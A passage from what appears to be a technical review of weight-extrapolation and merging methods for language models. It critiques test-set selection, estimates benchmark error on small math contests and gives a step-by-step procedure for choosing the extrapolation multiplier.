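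These results concern merging, where separate multipliers can reduce interference between tasks. DV-BASI, from Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Optimization Stagnation* (a third Wang), applies the idea to a single fine-tuned model as well. Each round takes the current weights θ, subtracts the pre-trained weights to get a difference δ, and learns one coefficient c for each block:

new block = θ + cδ

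When adjusting c no longer improves accuracy, the next round starts from the new weights. For a single fine-tuned model, each round only rescales the original update, block by block. For example, coefficients of 0.1 and then 0.2 multiply a block's update by 1.1 × 1.2 = 1.32 in total. Later rounds therefore restart the optimizer without adding new search directions.

After ordinary fine-tuning on image tasks, DV-BASI raised average accuracy from 82.04% to 82.74%. Of the 20 entries in the results table, which lists the UCF101 dataset twice, 17 improved and three stayed the same. The median gain was only about 0.2 points. The fact that no score fell is less impressive than it looks, because the procedure keeps the model that does best on what the paper calls the "validation/test set". If that set included test images, this selection would make a lower score very unlikely.

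A separate test on merged CLIP models of three sizes, using unlabelled images, compared one learned multiplier for the whole difference with one per block. The single multiplier raised accuracy by 0.4, 0.8 and 0.1 points, and the per-block multipliers raised it by 1.0, 2.5 and 0.6. Moving the same distance in a random direction left accuracy at about 5%.

| Method | What has its own multiplier | How the method sets it | Labels | Gradients |
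|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExPO | the whole model | search | no, but needs a reward model | no |
| LiNeS | each layer, by a fixed rule | search or preset | usually | no |
| aTLAS | each block of each task vector | gradient descent | in the main tests | yes |
| DV-BASI | each block | repeated gradient descent | optional | yes |

The last two methods in effect train a very small number of parameters, so a fair baseline for them is ordinary fine-tuning that also uses the validation data, rather than the model at λ = 1.

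### Selecting on the test set

Suppose five models are equally good and each measured score has an independent random error of about one point. The highest score will be about 1.2 points too high on average. With 26 models, the excess is about two points. Testing the models on the same questions makes their errors similar, which reduces the excess but does not remove it.

Wei and colleagues report 26 RELEX forecasts for each model, covering four observation windows and up to seven target steps. They scored these on the MATH test set and mention no separate validation set for choosing between them. The next table compares RELEX's main MATH results with the average of its four windows at step 500 (in %):

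| Model | RELEX, average of four windows | RELEX, main result | Two-checkpoint line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 70.9 | 71.6 | 70.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 84.6 | 85.6 | 82.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 86.7 | 87.4 | 87.2 |

The main results are 0.7 to 1.0 points above the score from an average window. Using the average score instead would shrink RELEX's lead over the two-checkpoint line on the smaller models and reverse it on the largest. However, Wei and colleagues did not always report their highest number. For Qwen3-8B, the reported 87.4% matches the forecast for step 750, and three other forecasts in the sweep scored higher.

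The sweep also requires more training than the 15 or 20% of the full run reported in the main results, because comparing windows of up to 125 steps means training for 125 steps, or 25%. Choosing the window and target on held-out MATH training problems would have avoided using the test set for those choices, with the same amount of training.

### How little thirty problems can show

Competition benchmarks add a larger source of error. Wei and colleagues sampled eight answers to each AIME and HMMT problem. They do not state the number of problems, but all 63 of their scores on these benchmarks match multiples of 1/240, allowing for rounding, as they would with 30 problems and eight answers each.

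On HMMT 2025, the smallest model scored 0.4% (1 of 240 answers correct) after full training and 2.1% (5 of 240) with RELEX. If the two models were equally good and all answers were independent, six correct answers would split at least this unevenly about 22% of the time.

The answers are not independent, because each problem has eight of them. All five correct answers could have come from one problem that the model can sometimes solve. Sampling 800 answers to that problem instead of eight would measure the model's success rate on it very precisely, but there would still be only one such problem, and a different set of 30 problems might contain none or three.

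For a single model, the squared standard error of its score is

V/30 + W/(30k)

where k is the number of answers per problem, V measures how much the model's chance of success varies between problems, and W is the average randomness of one answer. More samples shrink only the second term. Take a model that scores 20%. If it has a 20% chance on every problem, V is zero and eight samples bring the standard error down to 2.6 points. If it always solves six problems and never solves the other 24, W is zero and the standard error stays at 7.3 points, however many answers it writes.

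Comparing two models on the same problems reduces the standard error, since a problem that is hard for both lowers both scores. V then measures how much the *difference* between the models varies from problem to problem. If that difference has a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, 30 problems give a standard error of 5.5 points, and reducing it to one point takes 900 problems.

For Qwen3-4B, the difference between RELEX and full training varied widely by contest. RELEX got 11 more correct answers on HMMT 2025, 11 fewer on AIME 2026 and the same number on AIME 2025. Each model got 138 out of 720 right over the three contests, but reporting only HMMT would have shown a gain of 4.6 points for RELEX.

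### Comparing at equal cost

An extrapolated model should be compared with the best checkpoint that training could have produced with the same total compute, including the search for the distance. ExPO's best run, with the search, used about a quarter of the compute of the full DPO run. Judging by the 20% and 40% models, DPO with that much compute would probably have reached a length-controlled win rate of about 13% on AlpacaEval, compared with 21.3% for the extrapolated model.

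The search also used 1,000 development instructions that the ordinary models did not train on. The final version of the ExPO paper does not report a control in which the ordinary models also train on the preference pairs for those instructions, but the extra training would probably have little effect. At 128 pairs per step, it would add about eight steps. The 48 additional steps from the 10% model to the 20% model raised the win rate by 2.5 points, so eight more might add 0.4 points, compared with 8.4 from extrapolation.

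Zheng and colleagues found that ExPO usually amplified side effects that preference training had already caused, so testing other abilities on θ0 and θ1 first shows which are most at risk. They also note that the general benchmarks used different prompt templates from the chat tests, which may explain part of the losses. Scoring both models in both formats would distinguish a lost skill from a formatting problem.

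### A working procedure

The following steps suit a single update and one multiplier:

1. **Separate the prompts.** Use one set to search for λ, another for side effects and a third for the final test. Do not look at results on the third set until the search is over.
2. **Check the line.** Score λ = 0, 0.5 and 1. If the halfway model is already as good as the fine-tuned one, try values below 1 before going further out. Note any ability that fell between 0 and 1.
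3. **Start small.** For a fully trained model, try 1.1, then 1.3 and 1.5. A run that stopped very early may need much larger values. One released model collapsed even at 1.1, so read some of the answers at every step.
4. **Watch for early signs of collapse.** Record average answer length, the share of answers without an end token, and the share that the grader cannot read. Look for repetition and stray formatting tokens too. Averages can hide the start of the problem: if answers normally take 500 tokens and the limit is 4,096, a model that fails to stop 2% of the time raises the average by only about 72 tokens.
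5. **Narrow the range.** Search between the neighbours of the best value. When two values score about the same, take the smaller one, since scores can drop quickly past the peak.
6. **Fix λ and check for side effects.** Compare the new model with θ1 on the second set of prompts, including tasks that training did not target. If it fails, return to the search.
7. **Test once.** Run the extrapolated model, θ1 and the best equal-cost checkpoint on the same test questions. Report how many multipliers the search tried, and calculate the error from the number of separate problems rather than the number of sampled answers.
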